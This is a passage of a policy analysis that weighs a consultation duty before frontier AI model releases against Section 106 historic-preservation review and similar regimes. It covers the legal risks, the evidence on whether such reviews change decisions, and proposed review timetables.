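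Courts also make it easier to sue over a skipped procedure. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court explained that someone living beside the site of a proposed federal dam could sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. The hospital likewise would not need to prove that consultation would have changed the release date, but it would still need a real stake. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Court rejected an environmental group's argument that it could sue because, with so many members, some would probably visit the affected forests.

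Standing is therefore another reason to define the affected area by kind of effect. A finding that the model threatens everyone running a particular records system would identify a group of plausible plaintiffs, which a finding that it threatens "society" would not. Patients in general would have trouble suing, but a hospital association could sue on behalf of a member that had standing itself.

Congress should also leave out section 1110's "direct harm" requirement, because most harm from a model comes through its users. If Congress limited lawsuits to issues people had raised in comments, it would need an exception for facts the government had kept secret from them.

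### Whether releasing a model is speech

Section 106 rarely raises free-speech problems because it mainly governs what federal officials do. A standstill, however, would stop a private company from publishing a model, and the company's lawyers would call that a prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers even though the Nixon administration claimed that publication would endanger national security.

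The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required export licenses for strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to post an encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and applicants could not get prompt review by a judge. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

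In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a law professor named Peter Junger wanted to publish encryption programs for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have more room to regulate it because code makes computers do things. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because it found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

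The First Amendment argument is harder to make for model weights than for source code. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's program works by reading it, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers. Researchers do study weights with software, though, and a developer may publish them so that others can check its claims. Courts have barely begun to consider such questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling didn't concern the publication of weights.

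The government's best reply to a claim of prior restraint is that a consultation duty lets the company publish regardless of what the agency concludes. It could add that the example model's hacking ability, not an opinion the company wants to express, triggers the review. If a court accepted that, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied and, largely because of national security concerns, upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

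The company would answer that a delay is still a restraint. The strength of that argument depends on how long the delay lasts and how it ends. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required a film censorship board to act within a short fixed period and to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film. A standstill of a few weeks with a firm end date would fit that case fairly well, but one that lasted until the agency decided it was ready would not.

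The First Amendment risk also depends on which danger the review tests for. A hacking test is relatively safe, because breaking into a computer is conduct. A review of models that explain biology is more open to challenge, because the explanation is information. A test for persuasive or misleading political content would be the riskiest, because the government would be delaying a model over the ideas it might spread.

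### What a developer must reveal

A review also needs information from the company, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to state in some advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Governments have since relied on the case to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about products, provided the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

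A requirement to disclose test scores, launch dates and incident counts would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a required risk assessment would be harder to defend. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and plan to reduce the risk. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against another California law, which made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In both cases, the judges thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

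AI developers have begun to make similar arguments. At the end of 2025, xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is mildly encouraging for disclosure rules but doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

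Section 106 avoids much of this problem because the agency writes the finding of harm itself. An AI law could likewise require facts from the developer and leave the opinions to officials. The suggested requirement that the chief executive publicly answer an independent board when negotiations fail is more open to legal challenge. The law could reduce that risk by requiring the company only to state which of the board's recommendations it will follow.

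Trade secrets raise a Fifth Amendment question because the government must pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The case concerned research data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. If the agency had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, disclosing it later could be a taking. Disclosure was not a taking if Monsanto knew from the law when it submitted the data that the agency might disclose it, because the company had then accepted that risk in exchange for registration.

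An AI agency could give the same warning, but the bargain would be weaker because a model release needs no registration. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for part of a farmer's crop. A developer could argue that permission to release a model is not a special benefit either.

The tiered review would avoid most of this dispute, because hospitals would not see the training methods or the weights. The company would probably have a weak claim if officials showed the attack results to a few hospital staff under confidentiality agreements, and a much stronger one if they published its training methods. Even then, *Monsanto* suggests that the usual remedy is compensation afterward rather than an order blocking the disclosure. Warner's bill carries more risk here than a duty to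 share test results, because it would give the NSA the weights, and a leak could destroy most of their value.

### The most exposed designs

An open-ended ban on publishing weights would be the easiest to challenge under the Constitution, especially if officials could extend it whenever they disliked a model's likely output. Requiring a developer to give its views on social harms in a public report is also vulnerable, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the leading American developers. A fixed standstill based on hacking tests, with confidential reporting of facts, is much more likely to survive. A condition on federal contracts would be safer in most respects, although the government can't use its purchasing power to control what a company says outside the contract.

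The constitutional risk is highest where consultation matters most. In March the example model's developer would be selling a service that runs on its own computers, so a rule about the launch date looks much like ordinary business regulation. In September it would be publishing a file for anyone to study, which is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. Congress should therefore write the two standstills as separate provisions and state that each survives if a court strikes down the other. It should also include the evidence on hacking and irreversible release in the statute's findings, because the government would need that evidence to justify the September delay.

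## Whether review without a veto changes decisions

The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation reports that federal agencies review about 120,000 projects a year under Section 106, and that only about 2,000 of those reviews end in a finding of adverse effect. It concludes that roughly 98% of projects "are designed in ways that avoid adverse effects". But this figure doesn't measure how often a review changed a project, so it isn't enough to justify a consultation duty before AI releases.

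### What the 98% figure counts

The 98% includes every review that ends without an adverse effect, whatever the reason. If the state moves its bridge upstream after the preservation officer objects, and the mill survives, that review counts. So does the review of a plan to repave a parking lot with nothing historic near it, or one in which the agency carelessly overlooked a burial ground. A narrower definition of harm would also raise the figure, even if no more buildings survived.

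Data from state offices narrow the question a little. The Society for American Archaeology's *What Is the NHPA?* uses National Park Service figures for 2018, when the offices reported more than 109,800 undertakings. About 17% of these, or roughly 18,700, involved historic properties or effects on them. The remaining 91,000 or so probably never threatened anything historic. Of the undertakings with effects, 4%, or about 750, needed a formal agreement. If Section 106 changes many projects, most of them must be among the roughly 18,000 that involved historic properties or effects on them but needed no formal agreement. Planners moved a road or changed a design in some of these, but others were only harmless work, such as repairing an old roof with matching slate.

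A longer series has the same gap. PlaceEconomics' *The Cumulative Impact of the Historic Preservation Fund* (2023), which the state officers' national association commissioned, covers 2001 to 2021, when state offices found no historic properties or no effect about 1.95 million times and an effect about 458,000 times. These are counts of findings, not projects, and "effect" includes harmless changes. The offices also signed 14,535 memoranda of agreement and 4,762 programmatic agreements, which set procedures for a whole program or a complicated project. The two types total about 920 agreements a year.

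Defenders of the law sometimes claim more than these numbers support. Popular Archaeology's *In Defense of Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act*, by the founder of a heritage consulting firm, says that about 900,000 projects in the same period involved a significant property or an adverse effect. It adds that developers altered, redesigned or withdrew most of them, but it cites no study. The 900,000 seems to be the sum of PlaceEconomics' counts of eligible properties and of effects, which would count some projects twice.

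The founder's experience of more than 1,000 reviews is more useful. When the firm began work on an Air Force training range in Arizona in 1999, the commander warned that archaeology would end there the day it stopped a flight. It has not stopped one in more than 25 years, but the military has kept its training away from nearly all the areas that Tribes identified as sacred. This is a real change that put little burden on the Air Force. The national counts would not show it, because none of them records what a project looked like before its review.

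### What agencies did after the Council objected

The National Conference of State Historic Preservation Officers' *Section 106* (2026) describes the review as "a consultation process, not an approval process". The hardest test of such a process is what an agency does after talks fail and the Advisory Council criticizes the project in writing.

The full Advisory Council on Historic Preservation rarely comments on a project. Its *Alternatives for Implementing Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act* (1998) reported that it saw about 3,400 cases in 1997. An exchange of letters settled about 1,600 of them, and about 780 ended in agreements. The full Council commented on only 14 projects. The report argued that agencies have more reason to sign an agreement because, without one, the agency head must personally document the decision. That is plausible, but Council comments would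 also be rare if preservation officers accepted weak terms because they knew the agency could go ahead anyway.

One of the better documented failures concerned the Navy's plan to add about 35 Growlers, its radar-jamming jets, at a base on Whidbey Island in Washington State. *Arbitrary and Capricious?* (Battisti, 2019), a law school paper by a Navy officer, reports that takeoffs and landings at one of the two airfields would rise from about 6,500 a year to 24,100. The Navy acknowledged that the noise would harm a nearby historic district but decided it couldn't avoid the increase, so the talks covered only how to make up for the harm. The Navy ended the talks in November 2018.

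The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation then recommended that the Navy do more to monitor the noise and deal with its effects. The secretary of the Navy replied 17 days later. According to Peninsula Daily News' *Navy declines to include Growler monitoring as mitigation* (2019), he rejected the recommendations to keep measuring the noise and study its effects further. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy Provides Response to ACHP* (2019) announced $887,000 to help preserve the historic Ferry House and put up interpretive signs.

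The Council had more influence over Lava Ridge, the Idaho wind farm near the Minidoka camp. E&E News' *Historic preservation agency urges BLM changes on massive wind farm* reported that the Council recommended substantial steps to avoid and offset the harm. The Bureau of Land Management (2024) responded by promising to make most of the unsigned draft agreement a condition of the permit. The company would have to survey the site intensively, the Bureau would treat any place it couldn't fully evaluate as historic, and consulting parties could comment on the plans for protecting each place. But the Bureau also noted that the state officer and the Council no longer had any formal role, so nobody outside the Bureau could make it accept a different reading of those conditions.

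The larger change to Lava Ridge came before the talks failed. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues final environmental review for proposed Lava Ridge wind project* said that the bureau's preferred version had half the original footprint, and credited ranchers, Tribes, local officials and the National Park Service, among others. The bureau approved that version in December 2024. The change can't be attributed to Section 106 alone, because the environmental review was running at the same time.

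In these two cases and Cape Wind, the agency approved the project with some conditions. Three famous disputes are a poor sample, and an agency head who has just given up on negotiating is unlikely to be open to persuasion. Still, the cases suggest that a consultation duty has most of its influence well before the final exchange of letters.

### How a procedure constrains without forbidding

Much of that early influence is probably invisible. An engineer who expects a review can look up the mill and move the ramp before anyone outside the office sees a drawing. This works only if the engineer can predict what reviewers will object to and the design is still easy to change. Redesign can also create new disputes. Section 106 helped move the Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line, between Iowa and Wisconsin, onto a modified route, but Schifman and Mackenzie report that the change came with a land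 exchange, which opponents then challenged in court.

Delay gives the other parties leverage only if the company can shorten it by agreeing to something. Suppose the example model would earn $200 million a month. If failed talks mean a 45-day wait, failure costs the company about $300 million, and it should be willing to spend $50 million on better filters to avoid that. If every release has to wait 45 days regardless of what the company agrees to, it loses the same $300 million but the delay gives it no reason to improve the filters. The hospitals would still gain time to prepare.

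Publicity works best when outsiders can compare companies. In 1989 the US government first published the amounts of various toxic chemicals that individual factories released, under a law that didn't limit the releases. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries, though some of them may have had more to cut. Still, unlike a long report on a single bridge, the figures named the polluter, came out every year and used the same units for everyone.

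An effective lawsuit against an agency needs someone who can sue, a mistake visible in the record, and a court order that would hurt the agency. But even a weak case can influence its decisions. Battisti thought a court should side with the Navy in the dispute over its Growler jets, but warned that one of the Council's findings, that discussion of alternatives had been severely limited, put the Navy at some risk. To reduce that risk, Battisti advised the Navy to reconsider holding further talks. Agency lawyers presumably routinely give similar advice in private.

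Private builders feel the risk of a lawsuit through their lenders. Schifman and Mackenzie say that investors price in this risk even though the government usually wins. They blame the collapse of the solar project in the *Quechan* case mainly on cheaper rival technology and lost financing, but think the injunction added to the project's problems at a critical moment.

An agreement can make a concession last after the pressure that produced it has ended, provided someone checks compliance and has power over the builder. At Lava Ridge, the Bureau could impose terms without an agreement because the company still needed a permit from it.

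### What other assessments have changed

Environmental impact statements have the longest research record. An agency must study a major project's effects and compare alternatives, but it may still choose a harmful option. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 predictions from 29 statements with what happened and found fewer than a third clearly accurate. A statement can improve a decision even if some of its predictions are wrong, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants an agency to forecast an AI model's effects.

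The threat of having to write a statement may affect decisions more than the statement itself. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the law professor Bradley Karkkainen noted that agencies produced about 500 full statements a year and about 50,000 shorter assessments. Agencies often promised mitigation to keep a project's expected effects below the level that requires a full statement. This gave planners a reason to reduce the harm, although agencies seldom checked whether the measures had worked. Nobody knows how much harm this prevents. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that agencies kept little data on the costs and benefits of their environmental reviews.

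In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, Serge Taylor argued that environmental impact statements gave an agency's environmental specialists more influence when informed outside critics could sue. At an AI developer, the equivalent specialists would be the safety engineers who think a model's filters need another month of work before release.

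Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that may affect protected species, much as it consults a preservation officer under Section 106. But the Act also bars the agency from going ahead if the project is likely to jeopardize a species' survival or to destroy or damage its critical habitat, unless a committee of senior officials grants an exemption, which it rarely does.

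In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015), Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined all 88,290 consultations the Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Of these, 6,829 reached the formal stage and only two ended with a finding of jeopardy. The Service did not stop or extensively alter any project through such a finding. Malcom and Li, who worked for a conservation group, took this as evidence that the law obstructs much less than its critics say. It could also mean that agencies dropped or changed their worst plans before the Service could reject them. The data can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that the 98% figure can't. So a low number of refusals is weak evidence of how much any review changes decisions, even one with a veto.

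The Endangered Species Act also rewards builders who follow the terms of a formal consultation by protecting them from penalties if their projects accidentally kill some protected animals. Congress could offer AI developers similar protection from lawsuits, which would make them much more willing to cooperate. But this protection would have a serious drawback if the agency had misjudged the model, because people the model harmed might be unable to sue.

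Canada requires an algorithmic impact assessment before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the resulting score places the system in one of four levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. For example, a system that scores 58% is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction lowers its score to about 49%, which is Level II, where the system can make the decision without a human. This gives designers a good reason to add safeguards, but the department answers the questions itself and benefits from a lower score.

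It is hard to tell how well departments comply. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 uses of AI in the Canadian government. Departments had posted fewer than two dozen assessments by then. The rule probably didn't cover many of the 303, so the gap overstates noncompliance, but the public could not check which ones it covered.

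The European Union's AI Act regulates the developers themselves. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers must document their models. If a model poses a "systemic risk," its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

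The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need approval before a release, and nobody has to consult hospitals about it. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of what they change.

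An older European law did delay a release. In June 2023 Google was about to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU when Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until July and gave users more information and control over their data. This is only one case, and the regulator could do more than comment. Italy's privacy authority had blocked ChatGPT that spring, so Google knew what could happen if it ignored the Irish regulator.

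### Whether the same pressures would reach AI developers

Competition makes developers want to avoid delay, which should make them more willing to bargain. It also makes them reluctant to take precautions alone. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rule that bound every American developer would reduce this reluctance, because each company would know that its rivals also had to consult. The rule would not bind a foreign developer that published weights from abroad, and American companies would raise that objection in negotiations.

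Competition also makes some changes harder to make late than others. The example model's developer could add a filter or restrict access a few weeks before March. Retraining the model that late would put the developer behind its competitors, so reviewers who wanted a less dangerous model would have to be involved many months earlier.

It should help the agency that there are only a handful of frontier developers, because each would be back every few months. A county highway department might face one difficult Section 106 review in a decade. A developer that broke a promise would find it harder to be believed at its next review. But the same few companies employ many of the people who understand the models best, and officials may hope to work for them later.

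The AI companies' wealth reduces the pressure from lawsuits. A bank may refuse to finance a power line until the litigation is over, but a rich AI developer with a finished model can release it without asking a bank. A small risk of losing in court two years later would do little to deter it. The law would have to allow quick court orders or very large fines to have a similar effect.

Concern for reputation is not a very reliable check on AI developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety, only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking an international safety commitment. There is no obvious sign that customers left. A harm finding could even be good advertising. Unlike a finding that a bridge would ruin a mill, an official finding that a model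 can break into well-defended networks would give investors evidence that the model is very capable.

The agency could reduce that problem by publishing how well each company's safeguards work instead. If testers got past one company's filters in 40 of 1,000 attempts and past its rival's in 5, a hospital could use those results to choose between the two, and the first company would have a reason to improve. As with the factory figures, the test would have to be the same for every company.

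The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is a modest sum for the largest of these companies, though a government contract can reassure other buyers. But being a customer can make the government a less demanding reviewer. The Navy, for example, was judging the noise of jets it wanted to fly, and the Commerce Department would answer to a president whose military and intelligence agencies might want the example model as soon as possible.

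### Paperwork or leverage

A pre-release consultation duty could become paperwork that makes a company look more responsible without making anyone safer. Suppose a developer chooses a March 1 release date a year ahead and plans its marketing around it. Its lawyers update the report they filed for the last model. The agency is short of staff and mostly summarizes the company's own tests. Health-ISAC, the hospitals' warning network, sends the same comments as last time because those changed nothing. The agency acknowledges the comments, and the model comes out on March 1. When criminals later use it to shut down a hospital, the company points out that it consulted hospitals before the release.

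Much of the evidence fits this story, including the Navy's signs and Canada's missing assessments. Agencies can also find ways around a review. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation said in slides for a 2026 conference that adverse effects were about as numerous as in previous years, but that emergency notifications had increased significantly. Under the Section 106 emergency procedure, consulting parties may get only seven days to comment. President Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, so the increase doesn't prove that agencies were abusing the procedure. But an AI law would need its own exception for urgent security fixes, and developers might claim that many of their releases qualified. Congress should at least state that completing a consultation is not evidence that a release was reasonable.

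The case for review without a veto is that it would give hospitals something to bargain with, even if the company still made the final decision. Hospitals now have no right to learn what the example model can do before its release, and no official has to answer their objections. Under a consultation duty, the company would have to show its test results and release plan to CISA, the agency that helps hospitals defend their networks. An engineer who thought the filters were too weak would have an ally outside the company. If an attack followed, there would be a dated record of what the company knew and what it had decided not to do.

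Consultation could also help when the developer changes nothing. A hospital that learns about a dangerous model can protect itself, while people who learn that the state will demolish the mill can do little except photograph it. The small hospital would be exposed to attacks for 55 days while it installed a fix. If consultation gets it the fix 30 days before the release, it is exposed for only 25 days, and the company keeps its launch date. This only works if the software maker has a fix ready and criminals don't learn about the flaw from the warning. Early access to fixes also doesn't help a hospital whose old scanner will never get one. But Section 106 can rarely offer this benefit, so the preservation record probably understates what consultation could do for AI.

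The pessimists are probably right that review without a veto would not move launch dates, which companies choose for commercial reasons and would defend hard. They are less convincing about filters, staged access and early warnings, which are closer to the changes agencies have been willing to make when the burden was small, such as moving a ramp or keeping training away from a sacred site. A duty without a veto looks weakest for the September release, where the date is most of what remains to negotiate.

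An AI law could at least produce better evidence than Section 106 has. The developer could file its intended release plan at the start of the consultation, and at the end the agency could publish a list of what had changed, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A developer might pad the first plan with terms it meant to give up, so the agency should also compare the final terms with those of the company's previous release. With several companies each releasing a few models a year, two or three years of records should be enough to tell whether the reviews were changing anything.

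## Time, cost and the number of reviews

An AI review has to be quick, because consultation can change a release only while the developer is still willing to change it. Most Section 106 reviews are short, although the process has a reputation for being slow and complaints about delay were a large part of the case for the 2026 Act. Steps without a deadline tend to be the slowest.

### Which steps have deadlines

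The 2004 regulations, which the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation says still apply except where they conflict with the new Act, limit some steps and leave others open:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Preservation officer objects to a finding that no historic properties are affected | 30 days |
| Advisory Council gives an opinion on that dispute | 30 days |
| Preservation officer or consulting party objects to a finding of no adverse effect | 30 days |
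| Advisory Council gives an opinion on that dispute | 15 days, or 30 with an extension |
| Advisory Council decides whether to join talks over an adverse effect | 15 days |
| Advisory Council comments after talks fail | 45 days |
| Agency draws the area, searches it, evaluates what it finds and negotiates an agreement | None |

According to the Advisory Council's guidance, *30-Day Review Timeframes* (2018), the 30-day limits apply at points where a review might end, so that an agency can tell whether it has finished. Each 30-day period starts only when the preservation officer has complete documentation. If the highway agency forgets to send photographs of the mill, the officer can ask for them, and the 30 days begin when they arrive.

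An AI law needs the same rule, because otherwise a developer could file a thin report and wait. But an agency could abuse the rule by asking for one more test every month. Congress could allow the agency only one request for missing material, within five days of the filing.

If a bridge project used the last four time limits in the table in full, one after another, they would take 120 days. When a review lasts much longer than that, the extra time goes to surveys, evaluation and negotiation. When the Council issued an earlier version of the rules in 2000, it explained that there is "no such clock for consultation alone". An agency only has to make a reasonable effort and then move on.

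Schifman and Mackenzie want Congress to require a schedule for every project, with default deadlines for the open-ended steps. Congress set similar deadlines for environmental reviews in 2023, giving agencies two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, subject to extensions. For AI, the agency's own testing and the negotiation with the developer most need deadlines.

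### The dispute over delay

Schifman and Mackenzie base much of their argument about delay on the SunZia power line, which took 15 years to get through federal permitting. Agencies had to consider the line's effect on views across an area twice the size of Delaware, and surveying an area that large can take years. Schifman and Mackenzie suggest limiting the area to about three miles from the project. They also argue that the risk of a lawsuit costs money even when nobody sues, because developers choose longer routes or pay for extra studies to avoid one.

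The 15 years cover all of SunZia's federal permitting, so they are weak evidence of how much of the delay Section 106 caused. The National Conference of State Historic Preservation Officers (NCSHPO) makes a broader version of this complaint in *Show Your Work* (2026). It wants critics to produce national data on how often the cause of a delay was Section 106 rather than engineering, financing or another law, but nobody seems to have such data.

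The state officers have some evidence of their own, but it is not very strong. In an August letter to the Advisory Council, NCSHPO (2026) reported that its members, when polled, overwhelmingly said they finish reviews in far less than 30 days. They also said that agencies often start consulting only after a project has been in development for months or years. Preservation officers have an obvious interest in saying this. Popular Archaeology claims that developers could proceed within 30 days, and often within a week, in about 3.4 million cases from 2001 to 2021, but its figures seem to be counts of decisions rather than measurements of time.

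Others share the state officers' diagnosis. In September, members of Congress from both parties circulated a letter blaming late starts, incomplete information and too few agency staff, according to NCSHPO's *Across the Aisle, Across Chambers* (2026). The National Coalition to Protect and Strengthen Section 106, which has more than 600 members, including tribal governments, asked Congress to examine actual review times before changing the law. NCSHPO (2025) listed the problems its offices mention most, and the first was that federal agencies lack staff and leave too much of the work to the states.

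State offices are short of money too. They reviewed about 101,200 federal projects in fiscal 2025, according to NCSHPO's *When the Facts Don’t Fit the Narrative, Blame Section 106* (2026). That year the 59 offices shared $62.15 million in federal funds, the same amount as in fiscal 2023. This would be about $614 per review if they spent it all on reviews, but they also have other duties. Tribal offices are often worse off. Schifman and Mackenzie note that a House committee acknowledged this 20 years ago, in its report on a bill that would have treated 30 days of silence as consent.

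Spending on records does seem to speed up reviews. Utah's preservation office, which is fully digital, reports completing about 98% of its reviews within seven days, and Washington State's system allows a turnaround of three or four days. These figures measure the offices' response times and exclude the months an agency may spend on surveys beforehand. The ACHP is building an AI platform to help planners find historic places earlier, but doesn't expect to launch it until the end of fiscal 2027.

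The two sides are mostly describing different projects. State officers are probably right that the typical review is quick. Schifman and Mackenzie accept that only a small share of projects have adverse effects, but they object to how reviews work for the large energy and infrastructure projects that make up much of that share. Utah's seven days are a reasonable target for reviewing a minor chatbot update. A review of the example model would be more like one for a power line, because the model's effects are large, the evidence is disputed and many people would want a say.

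### Five ways to review a whole class at once

State officers and their critics agree on one remedy, which is to stop reviewing similar projects one at a time. The 2004 regulations allow five kinds of program alternative, and each has a plausible AI equivalent:

- A programmatic agreement sets special procedures for a whole program, a class of similar projects, or a project whose effects nobody can fully know in advance. In July 2026 the state officers, the Council and three federal power agencies completed one for running and maintaining transmission lines across several states. An AI developer could sign one for all the interface releases in a model family.
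- An exempted category needs no individual review, because its effects are predictable and likely to be minimal. The Council exempted routine work on Interstate highways this way, but kept review for historically important bridges. An AI agency could exempt models that only transcribe speech.
- A standard treatment is an agreed way to handle a common problem. The Council has considered one for repairing the outside masonry of old buildings. An AI version might fix how long every developer keeps its usage logs, so that nobody has to negotiate the number again.
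- With a program comment, the Council comments once on a category of projects instead of on each one. An independent AI board could do this for models that are no better at hacking than weights anyone can already download.
- Alternate procedures let an agency write its own version of the process, with the Council's approval. The Army has done so for its bases. The Energy Department might want its own procedures for testing models on nuclear subjects, where few outsiders could see the results.

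Writing such a shortcut takes time. The Council began work on a program comment for housing, building and transportation projects in May 2024 and approved the final version that December. The Federal Register notice describes two drafts and 196 sets of written comments. Some commenters wrote that shortcuts work best for specific, repetitive projects, and many doubted that a program comment suited such a wide range of work. Tribes feared that agencies would decide on their own that a project could not affect a sacred place, and the final text excludes projects where the agency has reason to expect such a place.

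That program comment lasts for 10 years, which would be far too long for AI. If an AI agreement also took seven months to draft and named particular models, some of them would be out of date before it took effect. The agreement should instead define the models it covers by test scores and safeguards, and expire after about a year.

### The FCC agreement for towers

Of the projects reviewed under Section 106, wireless towers are the most like model releases, because private companies build many of them and most are alike. The FCC's *Nationwide Programmatic Agreement for Review of Effects on Historic Properties* (2004) leaves most of the review work to those companies.

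A company first checks whether its tower is excluded from review. Exclusions cover replacement towers that are not substantially larger, temporary towers that stand for up to 24 months, and towers under 200 feet in large industrial parks or shopping centers if no historic property is within 500 feet. The company decides this itself and records the decision, but it must still contact Tribes about some excluded towers.

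If the tower is not excluded, its height normally sets the area in which the company must consider views:

| Height of tower | Distance to consider |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 feet | Half a mile |
| Over 200 and up to 400 feet | Three-quarters of a mile |
| Over 400 feet | One and a half miles |

Within that area, the company can generally rely on existing records instead of a new survey, except for places that matter to Tribes. It then sends its findings to the preservation officer, who has 30 days to respond. If the officer doesn't respond to a finding that no historic properties are affected, the review ends. If the officer doesn't respond to a finding of no adverse effect, the company files the case with the FCC, which has 15 days to step in if the filing is electronic.

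If the tower would do harm, the company must propose a way to reduce it, and the Council has 15 days to decide whether to join the talks. According to *Section 106 Review of Wireless Facilities* (Saint Onge, 2023), a training session by the FCC's preservation officer, the agency's staff get involved only when there is a possible adverse effect, a dispute or a request from a Tribe.

The agreement treats silence from a Tribe differently, in that the company should follow up rather than assume from one unanswered message that the Tribe has no interest. Tribes can also register the areas they care about, and an electronic system then sends them notices of towers proposed there.

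An AI agency could copy much of this. Hospitals could register the software they run, under strict secrecy, and receive a warning whenever tests showed that a new model could break into it. A model's score on a standard hacking test could set the level of review, as a tower's height does. If the score was low, the developer would only file a notice. If it was in the middle range, the developer would have to consult software makers and Health-ISAC, the hospitals' warning network. A high score would require a full review.

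A tower's height is a fairly good guide to how far away people can see it, but a model's hacking score is a rougher guide to how many hospitals it endangers. Anyone can also check a tower's height, while a developer that understated its model's score might go undetected for months. The agency should therefore rerun the test itself on a random sample of the models that developers place in the lower groups.

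The tower agreement took about four years to finish, counting from August 2000, when the Council set up the working group behind it, and it hasn't ended the complaints. *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers* (Stine, 2026) reported that the FCC voted in September 2026 to ease its environmental rules for towers. The agency's fact sheet, *Modernizing the Commission’s National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), cited an industry projection that the old rules would cost more than $2 billion over ten years. Those rules implement a different law, but the FCC also planned to consult Tribes about changing its preservation rules, according to Law360's *FCC To Consult With Tribes On NHPA Rules Covering Telecom*.

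### A timetable for the example model

Suppose the company files its test results and release plan on January 15 and wants to open the interface on March 1. The table uses Section 106's time limits where they exist. The other figures are guesses, marked as assumed.

| Step | Simple review | Contested review | Class-wide agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency tests the model and makes a finding | 14 days (assumed) | 14 days (assumed) | Company runs a standard test before filing |
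| Parties can object to a finding of no harm | 30 days | – | – |
| Agency can step in after reading the filing | – | – | 15 days |
| Independent board decides whether to join | – | 15 days | – |
| Talks | – | 30 days (assumed) | – |
| Board comments after talks fail | – | 45 days | – |
| Company answers the comments | – | 10 days (assumed) | – |
| Total | 44 days | 114 days | 15 days |
| Review ends | February 28 | May 9 | January 30 |

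A simple review would finish the day before the launch. A contested one would end 69 days after March 1, which is very long by industry standards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on November 9. A 114-day review would take about three-quarters of that time.

Both kinds of review would also take longer than the June executive order allows. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. Shorter limits would help. If parties had 10 days to object, a simple review would take 24 days and fit inside the window. A contested review could take 59 days, including 5 for the board to decide, 20 for talks, 15 for comments and 5 for the company's answer. The company could still launch on March 1 by filing at the start of January.

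But trusted partners get nothing during the order's window, and a consultation needs hospitals to take part, so the agency would have to brief Health-ISAC and the affected software makers as soon as it had its test results, on about day 14. Ten days is also too short for a rural hospital with one technician to respond in full. The agency should accept a short objection by the deadline and let the hospital add evidence while the talks continue.

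Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The company should be free to go ahead with the March release, because it can still withdraw the model. For the September release of the weights, the agency should get one 30-day extension, after which the company could publish them.

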